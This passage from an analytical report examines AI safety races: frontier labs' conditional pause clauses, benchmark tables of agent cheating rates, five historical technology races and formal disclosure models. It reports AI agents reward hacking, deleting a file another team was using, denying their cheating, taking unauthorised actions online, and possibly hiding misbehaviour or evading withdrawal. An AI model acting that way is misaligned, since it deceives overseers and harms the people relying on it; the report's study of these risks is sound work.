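Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is where the saviour premium is largest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to it.

The policy also sets rules for arguments about marginal risk, the danger that Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause. If such an argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The report must compare competitors' precautions with Anthropic's and explain what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

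Other companies adopted conditions of this kind in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its strictest threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. By that standard, Meta's model could become acceptable if a rival had already released an equally capable one.

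### The case for and against such clauses

The best argument for these clauses is that a safeguard may achieve little if a rival doesn't have it. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever capable model is easiest to misuse. Once a rival has released a capable model without safeguards, strict safeguards on another developer's model inconvenience its legitimate users and hardly slow the attacker.

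The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because each misaligned system can cause a catastrophe by itself. Suppose a rival has deployed a system with a p of 20%, and A is considering one with a p of 5%. If they fail independently, A's deployment raises the total risk from 20% to 24%. That is an increase of 4 percentage points, compared with 5 if the rival had deployed nothing, so the rival's deployment reduces the danger A adds by only a fifth. The reduction would be larger if both systems had the same faults, so that s was close to zero. A single clause that covers both misuse and misalignment can hide this difference between them.

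Critics object that conditional promises fail when they are needed most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) says the change abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

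GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* finds the replacement's regular risk reports useful because they cover both overall and marginal risk. This lets Anthropic announce that the industry as a whole has become too dangerous even when it thinks its own contribution is small. But GovAI also notes that the company's new safety goals are "no hard commitments", although Anthropic says missing them would reflect poorly on it.

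Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* separately criticizes the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Without such a standard, OpenAI may be able to weaken its safeguards considerably and still keep its promise to remain more protective than a rival. If its safeguards blocked 95% of attacks and a careless rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could fall to 60% and still be more protective. Its promise not to raise the overall risk meaningfully is a stronger limit, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had kept that promise.

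A developer also needs reliable information about its rivals to apply any of these clauses. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of its situations applies, and will have to use its best judgement. That judgement could rest on the same biased comparison that makes both developers hurry in Tan's model.

### Are some developers really safer?

Independent tests show large differences between models. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats at an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The table combines Faisal's figures with those in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard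 Tracker*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but a developer's name is a poor predictor of how often a particular model cheats. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's record changed within weeks, from the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra to the model with the best score in this test.

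The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But attempts to get around the safeguards on chemical weapons requests succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

An earlier British test put OpenAI and Anthropic in the opposite order. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A Chinese report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 7.8% to 9.1% for two from Anthropic.

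Some of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 cheated in 54 of 475 runs, or 11.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%. If both had the same number of runs, chance could easily explain the gap between them, though probably not the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Gray Swan's results are also uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

A bigger problem is that cheating on a task is very different from causing a catastrophe. The two may be related. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. But nobody knows how to convert a 3-point difference in cheating into a difference in p. The British researchers also found that neither questioning the models nor reading their written reasoning exposed all the cheating, so a model's low rate could be partly due to hiding its cheating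 well.

The most serious incidents point to faults that developers share. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a British evaluation in which agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online.

Broader ratings show a similar pattern. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company received more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. A developer could therefore have the best overall grade without being meaningfully better than its rivals at preventing the danger that matters most for the saviour premium.

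### Why developers may overrate themselves

People often think they are safer than others. In 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked drivers in the United States and Sweden to compare themselves with the other people in his experiment. About 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes put themselves in the safer half.

Difficulty can reverse this tendency. Don Moore and Paul Healy found in 2008 that people tended to think they had done better than others on easy quizzes and worse than others on hard ones. They attributed this to people knowing more about their own performance than about anyone else's. When a quiz is unexpectedly hard, people notice their own mistakes but don't see everyone else's.

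If developers reason in the same way, discovering that alignment is hard could reduce the safety advantage they think they have over their rivals, because a developer sees its own failed tests in detail and may hear little about its rival's. But it also knows about its own unpublished precautions and reads about its rival's accidents in the news, which would make its advantage seem larger. Neither study involved AI developers, so it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

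Outside reviewers can correct a developer's view of itself. The evaluator METR had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, a less favourable conclusion than Anthropic's. Such reviews are still unusual. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public safety data comes from developers' evaluations of their own models.

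### What would justify "better us than them"

A developer that claims to be safer than its rival should first be able to show that it is. The best evidence would be identical tests of both developers' most capable systems, including unreleased ones, run by an evaluator that doesn't depend on either for money. Gray Swan, for example, pays for its public tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but it also sells private evaluations to AI companies. The comparison would have to cover behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, such as sabotaging safety research or evading monitoring.

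The gap also has to be large after the developer allows for the chance that it is wrong. With D at 20 and an entry cost of 1, the premium covers the entry cost only if the expected gap is at least 5 percentage points. Suppose A thinks its system is either 10 points safer than B's or 10 points more dangerous. For the expected gap to reach 5 points, A would have to be 75% sure that its system is the safer one. If four developers each claim to be the safest, an outsider with no other evidence should give each claim only a 25% chance of being right.

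Evidence about the rival's plans matters just as much. The developer should be able to explain why its rival would deploy soon if the developer waited, and how going first would prevent that deployment or make the rival's system safer. The developer should also measure its own p for the system it would actually deploy if it hurried.

Finally, reversing the comparison tests whether safety is the developer's reason for racing. If independent tests found the rival's system 10 points safer, the same reasoning would require the developer to let the rival go first, unless the prize was large. A developer that would refuse is racing for another reason, such as profit or fear of the rival's power, and better safety evidence is unlikely to change what it does.

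## Check the result against earlier technology races

Models can show what a developer has reason to do, but not whether people who fear a shared danger behave that way. Governments and companies have competed over dangerous technologies before, and historians can now read many of their records. Five cases from 1942 to 2020 are useful for checking this. In each, it matters what danger people believed in, whether it threatened all the competitors, and whether each side knew what the other believed. It also matters who moved first, and whether people judged the technology too dangerous for anyone or only more dangerous in a rival's hands.

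These cases are evidence about how people respond to a shared danger, but not about how hard alignment is, because none of the technologies could pursue its own goals.

### The atomic bomb, 1942–1946

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans and burn up the whole planet. Everyone would have shared the catastrophe, and the risk depended on physics rather than on how careful the builders were. A German bomb would therefore have carried the same risk as an American one, which makes g zero.

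The physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In a 1946 report, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. They exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, but the losses were still always larger, by about 60% even at a temperature far beyond what any bomb of the time could produce. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the argument convincing but notes that the report left open a distant chance of some more complicated reaction, recommended further work and gave no probability.

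A famous number comes from a 1959 interview that the physicist Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent doubts that any calculation could have produced such a number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had headed the project's theoretical division, about it, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

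The number is still interesting as a statement of values. In the build-or-pause game, a threshold of three in a million would mean that the catastrophe was about 333,000 times as bad as winning was good. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. A player who was sure that Germany would explode a bomb anyway would not reason like this, because the danger of igniting the atmosphere would be the same whether or not the player built one. But Compton was speaking 14 years after the test, and a strict threshold was easy to set once the Nazis had lost and the atmosphere had not caught fire.

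A strict threshold can also look lax if risks are judged by the expected number of deaths, as Kent judges them. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Kent calculates that a risk of global catastrophe would have to be below about one in a million billion per year to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards.

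Accounts differ on how seriously the physicists took the danger. Stafford and colleagues write that the physicists remained worried until the test in July 1945, but Bethe told *Scientific American* that it had never occurred to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire.

The Germans may have had the same fear, but the Americans did not know about it. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control. He added that Hitler was not pleased by the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star. This fear probably had little to do with Germany's failure to build a bomb. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian says Heisenberg asked for so little money in 1942 that Speer concluded the scientists weren't serious.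 Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people. The American project employed more than 100,000 at its peak.

The Americans were therefore racing against a rival that had effectively dropped out. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for AI. One contributor, Karl Mueller, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's technology, whether or not those beliefs are true. Another, Sarah Kreps, thinks the greatest danger could come during a long period when states cannot tell how close their rivals are.

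The United States kept developing the atomic bomb after learning that Germany was nowhere near having one. An American intelligence mission found papers showing this in Strasbourg in late 1944. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at about that time, but almost everyone else stayed. Galison and Bernstein's *In Any Light* (1989) found that virtually no scientist challenged the bomb's development before Germany's defeat in May 1945. By then, officials saw Russia as a rival. At a meeting on 31 May, the future secretary of state James Byrnes proposed going as fast as possible to stay ahead while also trying to improve relations with Russia, and the others generally agreed.

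Building the atomic bomb first also did not keep the Soviet Union out of the race. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project was no larger than the German one in early 1945, and in May its leaders asked for only about 400 more people. After the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin turned the project into a crash programme. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, including 200,000 who were mainly mining uranium in East Germany.

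The Americans acted early in this race because they expected a rival to act, which fits the preemption model, except that they were wrong about the rival. The end of the race does not fit Tan's game, in which the first deployment decides the whole outcome.

The case provides little evidence of how people behave when they believe that a catastrophe is likely, because calculations had almost ruled out the danger before anyone had to decide whether to test. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could use well-understood physics to show that the energy losses exceeded the gains. The main difference with AI is that nobody can yet make a comparable calculation of the chance that a new system is dangerously misaligned, and informed people's estimates vary widely.

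### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission described a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

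The Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee under J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members who attended opposed an all-out effort. They mainly feared what people would do with a working bomb. Its power had no upper limit, so using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale. Six of the eight were also alarmed that the radioactivity from just a few large explosions might have global effects. The attacker might therefore share some of the danger, but most of the deaths would be in the country it attacked.

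Committee members Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", whoever owned it. But people who agreed about the weapon's power still reached three different conclusions, each corresponding to a different payoff table.

The six members of the majority wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reply. In terms of the build-or-pause game, they thought W and L were both small, so holding back was best whatever the rival did. One of them, Lee DuBridge, later supported this with a calculation that Galison and Bernstein describe. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. For any realistic target, about 30 atomic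 bombs would probably do as well as one Super. Since each Super would use up the materials for about eight atomic bombs and take extra time and effort, DuBridge thought it would be only two to three times as efficient for the same destruction.

Fermi and Rabi thought that whether the United States renounced the hydrogen bomb should depend on the Soviet response. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, which is how a player should act in a stag hunt. To address the problem of trust, they argued that a country that broke the pledge would be caught before it had many weapons, because it couldn't be sure a design worked without testing it, and other countries could probably detect the test from far away.

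Supporters of the bomb thought that coming second would be a disaster. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and Teller wrote that America's situation would then be "hopeless". They also saw almost no chance that the Soviet Union would hold back. Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example".

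In a written exchange between two members of the Commission, Lewis Strauss asked Henry Smyth whether the Soviet Union could build a Super and whether it might try. Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could risk being without one. Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked in return whether it could risk an international situation for which it was partly responsible. Strauss took q, the chance that the rival would hold back, as given, while Smyth thought it depended partly on what the United States did.

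President Truman approved the hydrogen bomb project on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. In a poll taken around that time, 73% supported the decision, but about half of respondents would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. Nobody made the Soviets such an offer. Truman had also forbidden officials and scientific advisers to discuss the subject in public, so Moscow could not have known how many leading American physicists thought the weapon should never exist.

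The scientists' views were less stable than their strong language suggests. On 21 October, Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon, and nine days later he signed the call to renounce it entirely. Fermi changed his mind during the committee's weekend meeting. An analyst who interviewed either man a week earlier could have wrongly predicted what he would recommend.

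#### What would waiting have cost?

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, compared the actual race with two imagined ones. In both, the United States holds back on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but keeps improving its atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union carries on regardless. The Americans start a crash programme only after August 1953, when the Soviet Union tests a bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion.

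| First test of a full hydrogen bomb | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the two countries would have finished within a few months of each other. York argues that this would hardly have mattered, because it takes years to go from a first test to a large stock of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. It would also have had 500-kiloton atomic bombs, more than 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

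In the alternative history York considers most probable, the Soviet bomb comes later because the Americans have not shown that a better design exists. Fallout from the 1952 test may also have given Soviet scientists clues about how the design worked. Here too, going first may have helped the rival catch up.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. EncycloSearch quotes his view that Soviet leaders would have seen it as either "a clever feint" or stupidity, and would have pressed ahead either way. This is strong evidence against Oppenheimer's hope that the Soviets would not build the bomb if the Americans didn't. It weakens York's conclusion less, because York assumes the Soviet Union would have carried on and argues that the United States had a large enough lead to wait and see.

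Unlike Truman, York knew how the race had ended. A leader who thought the Soviets might be a year from a bomb could reasonably have put L much higher. Still, the case supports the models' result that people who agree about how terrible a technology is can make opposite choices because they disagree about L and q.

Fermi and Rabi's proposal would be harder to apply to AI. A nuclear test shakes the ground and leaves traces in the air, but a company can train and test a powerful model inside an ordinary data centre. Kreps and colleagues add that nuclear weapons need recognizable infrastructure with few other uses, while civilian and military AI systems are often the same.

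### Biological weapons from 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, though nobody had promised him anything in return. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a leading power stopping first because a technology was dangerous to everyone.

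Nixon had other reasons besides the danger. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and his speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the country, "we'll nuke 'em". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that it made no sense for a rich country to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poor countries could copy. The United States therefore gave up very little by renouncing biological weapons. With W and L both close to zero, even a small extra danger makes holding back the best choice, whatever the rival does. The majority of Oppenheimer's committee had made the same argument about the hydrogen bomb, but this time, in 1969, the president and most of his advisers agreed with it.

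Dozens of countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty bans developing or possessing these weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a system that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on contagious diseases such as plague and smallpox.

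Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a lie. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States may have strengthened the Soviet suspicion by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

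The case fits the stag hunt with a low q on the Soviet side. The United States had publicly stated its fear of the weapons and acted on it, but this did not create common knowledge, because the people who mattered most did not believe it. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a country that has ended its weapons program from one that has continued it in secret.

But suspicion may not have been the real motive. Suspecting the Americans was convenient for people whose jobs depended on the programme, and Soviet biologists had another reason to exaggerate the threat, since military money could pay for research in genetics that their country had neglected. Most records of the top leaders' decisions are still closed, and those leaders may have wanted the weapons regardless of what they thought the Americans were doing.

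Biological weapons did endanger the country that owned them, but less than Nixon had described. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak ended there. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme. A serious accident can therefore leave rivals uninformed and fail to change even the behaviour of the country that suffers it.

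Biological weapons resemble AI more than nuclear weapons do in that inspectors have difficulty telling civilian from military work. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. But Nixon gave up weapons his generals hardly wanted, whereas advanced AI is the main product of the companies that build it, and governments expect large economic and military benefits from it. Nixon's decision is therefore weak evidence that anyone would give up something valuable without others doing the same.

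### Nuclear winter from 1983

In a December 1983 paper in *Science*, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to push temperatures over land far below freezing for weeks or months. If they were right, a country that destroyed all of its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack might still starve.

The nuclear winter debate is the closest historical parallel to the situation in this report. Both sides already had nuclear weapons when scientists told them of a new danger that threatened the attacker as well as the victim. The belief was also close to common knowledge. Soviet scientists joined the first public conference on the subject by satellite link, and a Soviet researcher, Vladimir Aleksandrov, ran his own climate model and got similar results.

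In theory, believing in nuclear winter should make a first strike less attractive, but how much less depends on what the attacker believed before. If a leader already saw a 90% chance of devastating retaliation, nuclear winter could raise the chance of ruin by only 10 percentage points. For a leader who thought a surprise attack was 90% likely to disarm the enemy, the chance of ruin would rise from 10% to 100%. The belief should therefore matter most to a side that thinks it could win.

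The historical evidence of an effect on policy is mixed. Ronald Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in an interview in February 1985, comparing it to the summer that failed after a volcanic eruption in the 1810s. But a month later, the Defense Department told Congress that the theory supported what the government was already doing, including its planned missile defence. *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), by the historian Lawrence Badash, describes a long scientific and political dispute that had little visible effect on American nuclear policy.

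More evidence suggests an effect on the Soviet side, though it comes mostly from one person's memory. In a 2000 interview, Mikhail Gorbachev said that the work of Russian and American scientists on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The Soviet stockpile began to shrink after 1986, and in 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. But Gorbachev had other reasons to want arms reductions, including a weak economy and the Chernobyl accident, and politicians may prefer to remember that science persuaded them.

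The science also became less certain. Sagan had suggested that 500 to 2,000 warheads, far fewer than either side had, might be enough to cause a climatic catastrophe, and he argued for reducing arsenals below that level. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be much milder than in the first models. Anyone who disliked Sagan's conclusion could now say that the threshold was unknown. This kind of uncertainty destroyed cooperation in the experiments with students.

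The case fits the ordinary model of nuclear deterrence, but it is not evidence that the danger of nuclear winter prevented a war, because the fear of retaliation already existed and would have prevented one anyway. Deployment also means something different for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could deploy thousands of warheads without causing a nuclear winter, and both continued to do so, whereas an AI developer profits by using the system, which also creates the danger.

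### Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

On 11 August 2020, President Putin announced that Russia had become the first country to register a vaccine against Covid-19 for general use. China had approved one for its soldiers in June. The Russian vaccine's name, Sputnik V, recalled the Soviet victory in the first space race. By then the developers had tested it on 76 volunteers and had not begun the large trial that would normally come before registration.

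A bad vaccine would mostly have harmed the people who received it, but the companies shared some of the risk, because people might have refused all vaccines if one had caused serious injuries. Everyone in the industry understood this, and each company knew that the others did.

On 8 September, four weeks after Putin's announcement, the heads of nine competing companies, including AstraZeneca, BioNTech, Moderna and Pfizer, signed a public pledge. They promised to ask for approval only after a large trial, designed to meet the standards of expert regulators, had shown that a vaccine was safe and effective. In the United States, the pressure to hurry came less from Russia than from President Trump, who had said a vaccine might be ready before the November election.

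The companies kept the promise. AstraZeneca paused its trials that same week because a volunteer fell ill, and its American trial did not resume until late October. Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 16 weeks after Russia registered Sputnik V. Coming second did them no harm. Pfizer's sales of the vaccine reached about $37 billion in 2021, while the European Union's regulator and the World Health Organization never approved Sputnik V. In a poll published in March 2021, 62% of Russians said they did not want the Russian vaccine.

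So a competitor moved first with fewer precautions, and the others did not follow. This is consistent with the models for three reasons. Several companies could sell everything they made, so second place was worth a great deal. Regulators would have refused an untested vaccine, so each company was confident that the others would wait, as with the common rule in Gan's model. And the precautions took months, not years, because companies and governments had paid for factories before the results were in.

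Kirill Dmitriev, the head of the Russian fund that financed the Covid-19 vaccine Sputnik V, also used a claim of relative safety to justify moving early. He argued that Sputnik V's method had a long record of safety, while some Western vaccines used new and unproven ones. An AI developer makes a similar argument when it says it should deploy first because it is safer than its rivals.

It is hard to know how much the pledge achieved. American regulators asked in October for about two months of safety data after vaccination, so the companies would have had to wait anyway. The pledge may have helped regulators resist political pressure, or it may have served mainly to reassure the public.

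The Russian gamble also turned out better than its critics feared. In February 2021, *The Lancet* published interim results from the large trial, showing an efficacy of 91.6%. Nobody could have known this in August, so the result does not prove that not waiting for the trial was a good decision. An AI developer that skips precautions and has similar luck may wrongly conclude that they were unnecessary.

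AI developers have no equivalent of the large vaccine trial, a test that regulators and competitors accept as good evidence of safety. Unlike a vaccine, an AI system may also recognize a test and behave better during it, and it might be able to prevent people from withdrawing it.

### Races that nobody ran

Historians write about the hydrogen bomb because two countries built it. If fear of a technology stops people early enough, there is no race and very little to write about. Teller later proposed bombs hundreds of times more powerful than any that existed, and neither country built them. Sweden gave up its atomic bomb program after two decades of work. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers around the world stopped them until the following year, when scientists agreed on safety rules.

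Studying only famous races can badly distort the lessons people draw. Suppose fear of a shared danger stopped 80 of 100 dangerous projects before they became well known, and rivals raced to complete the other 20. Someone who studied only those 20 would conclude that such fear never stops a project.

Two other biases work in the opposite direction. First, a country that appears to show restraint may have a secret programme. Before Soviet scientists began to defect in 1989 and revealed their country's secret biological weapons programme, a historian could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success for both superpowers. Other secret programmes may still be undiscovered. Second, nobody can study a race that ended in human extinction, so our survival of past races is not good evidence that such races are safe.

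The five cases are also not independent. The same two countries were the main rivals in three of them, and some of the same people took part in more than one. Teller raised the fear of burning the atmosphere, helped to disprove it, and then led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb. The cases can show that some behaviours are possible, such as stopping alone or carrying on after the rival has dropped out, but not how common they are.

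| Race | Danger people believed in | Would it harm all sides? | Did each side know the other believed it? | Judgment | Who moved first | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Burning the atmosphere | Yes | No | Absolute | United States, 1945 | Preemption, with a false belief about the rival |
| Hydrogen bomb | Mass killing and global fallout | Partly | No | Absolute | United States, 1952 | Stag hunt with little trust and a large feared loss |
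| Biological weapons | Uncontrollable epidemics | Partly | The Americans said so, but many Soviets doubted it | Absolute | United States stopped first, 1969 | Restraint best for one side, distrust on the other |
| Nuclear winter | Collapse of the climate | Yes | Mostly | Absolute | Nobody attacked | Nuclear deterrence |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Injuries and loss of trust in vaccines | Partly | Yes, among the nine companies | Absolute in the pledge, relative in Russia's claims | Russia, 2020 | Common rule, with a valuable second place |

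## Decide whether to disclose capabilities

The Americans hurried to build an atomic bomb partly because they didn't know how little the Germans had done. AI developers could avoid that mistake by telling each other how far along they are. But two developers that learned they were equally far along might hurry even more.

The effect also depends on whether a developer tells rivals how capable its systems are, tells them how to build such systems, or lets them check that it has slowed down.

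### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which teams give up precautions for speed, covers three cases. As before, μ is the spread of capability among the teams relative to how much full precautions slow a team down, and e is enmity, the share of value a team loses if its rival wins. The formulas here are for two teams.

**When neither team knows its own capability or the other's,** both choose the same level of precautions, μ/(2e), as explained earlier. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(2e), or zero if μ is at least 2e.

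**Each team knows only its own capability, x.** A strong team would probably win anyway, so cutting precautions mostly makes its own victory less safe. A weak team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose. If a team cuts its precautions z by a small amount ε, it lowers its expected payoff by εx/μ, because it would have won anyway with probability x/μ. The cut also lets it overtake a slightly more capable rival, which raises its expected payoff by zeε/[μ(1 − z′)], where z′ is the rate at which precautions rise with capability. The gain equals the loss when z = x/(1 + e). The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 2μ/3, so the chance of disaster is 1 − 2μ/[3(1 + e)]. When μ is above 1 + e, the strongest teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster becomes (1 + e)²/(3μ²).

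**Both teams know both capabilities.** Only the leader's margin, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with precautions z, the second team would have to cut its own precautions to just below z − Δ. Winning would then be worth about z − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth z(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose z = Δ/e, the most careful level at which its rival gains nothing by overtaking it. The margin averages μ/3, so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(3e) if μ is no more than e. If μ is larger, the chance is e(3μ − e)/(3μ²).

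| Enmity e | Spread μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest case in every row, but developers can no longer choose it. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to this case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now compare their models on public tests every few weeks. They can still decide whether to reveal progress that those tests miss.

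Private knowledge of capabilities is dangerous when both teams are weak, and public knowledge is dangerous when the teams are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close. At e = 1 and μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with private knowledge and 9.7% with public knowledge.

Beliefs about alignment can change whether secrecy or openness is safer. If safety work slows developers down twice as much, the effect is the same as halving μ, as between the second and third rows. Openness is slightly more dangerous than secrecy before that change and much safer after it. A greater fear of catastrophe also makes openness safer relative to secrecy, because it lowers enmity (e). At μ = 1, secrecy and openness both carry a 67% risk when e is 1. When e is 0.5, the risk is 56% with secrecy and 42% with openness. So developers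 have more reason to be open with each other about capabilities if they all think that alignment would slow them down a lot, or that a failure would be terrible for them.

### How much a small lead decides

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, replace this rule with a probability. A team whose score is d points higher wins with probability

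1/[1 + exp(−md)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the winner is random. A lead of 0.1 wins 60% of the time at m = 4 and 67% of the time at m = 7. As m grows without limit, any lead becomes enough and the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version.

Disclosure then has two opposite effects. Rivals may learn that they are far apart, in which case neither gains much by cutting precautions, or that they are close, in which case both do. The table shows the chance of disaster in each situation when e is 0.9. (These are new calculations from the draft's equations.)

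| Decisiveness m | The rivals learn they are level | The rivals learn one is a full point ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 10% |
| 7 | 68% | 10% |

A lead of one full point equals the speed a side gives up by taking full precautions, and a leader that far ahead does take full precautions. At m = 4, the laggard takes only 40% of full precautions, compared with 56% in a tie, but it wins only one time in six. Greater decisiveness makes a tie much more dangerous but hardly changes the danger when one side is well ahead.

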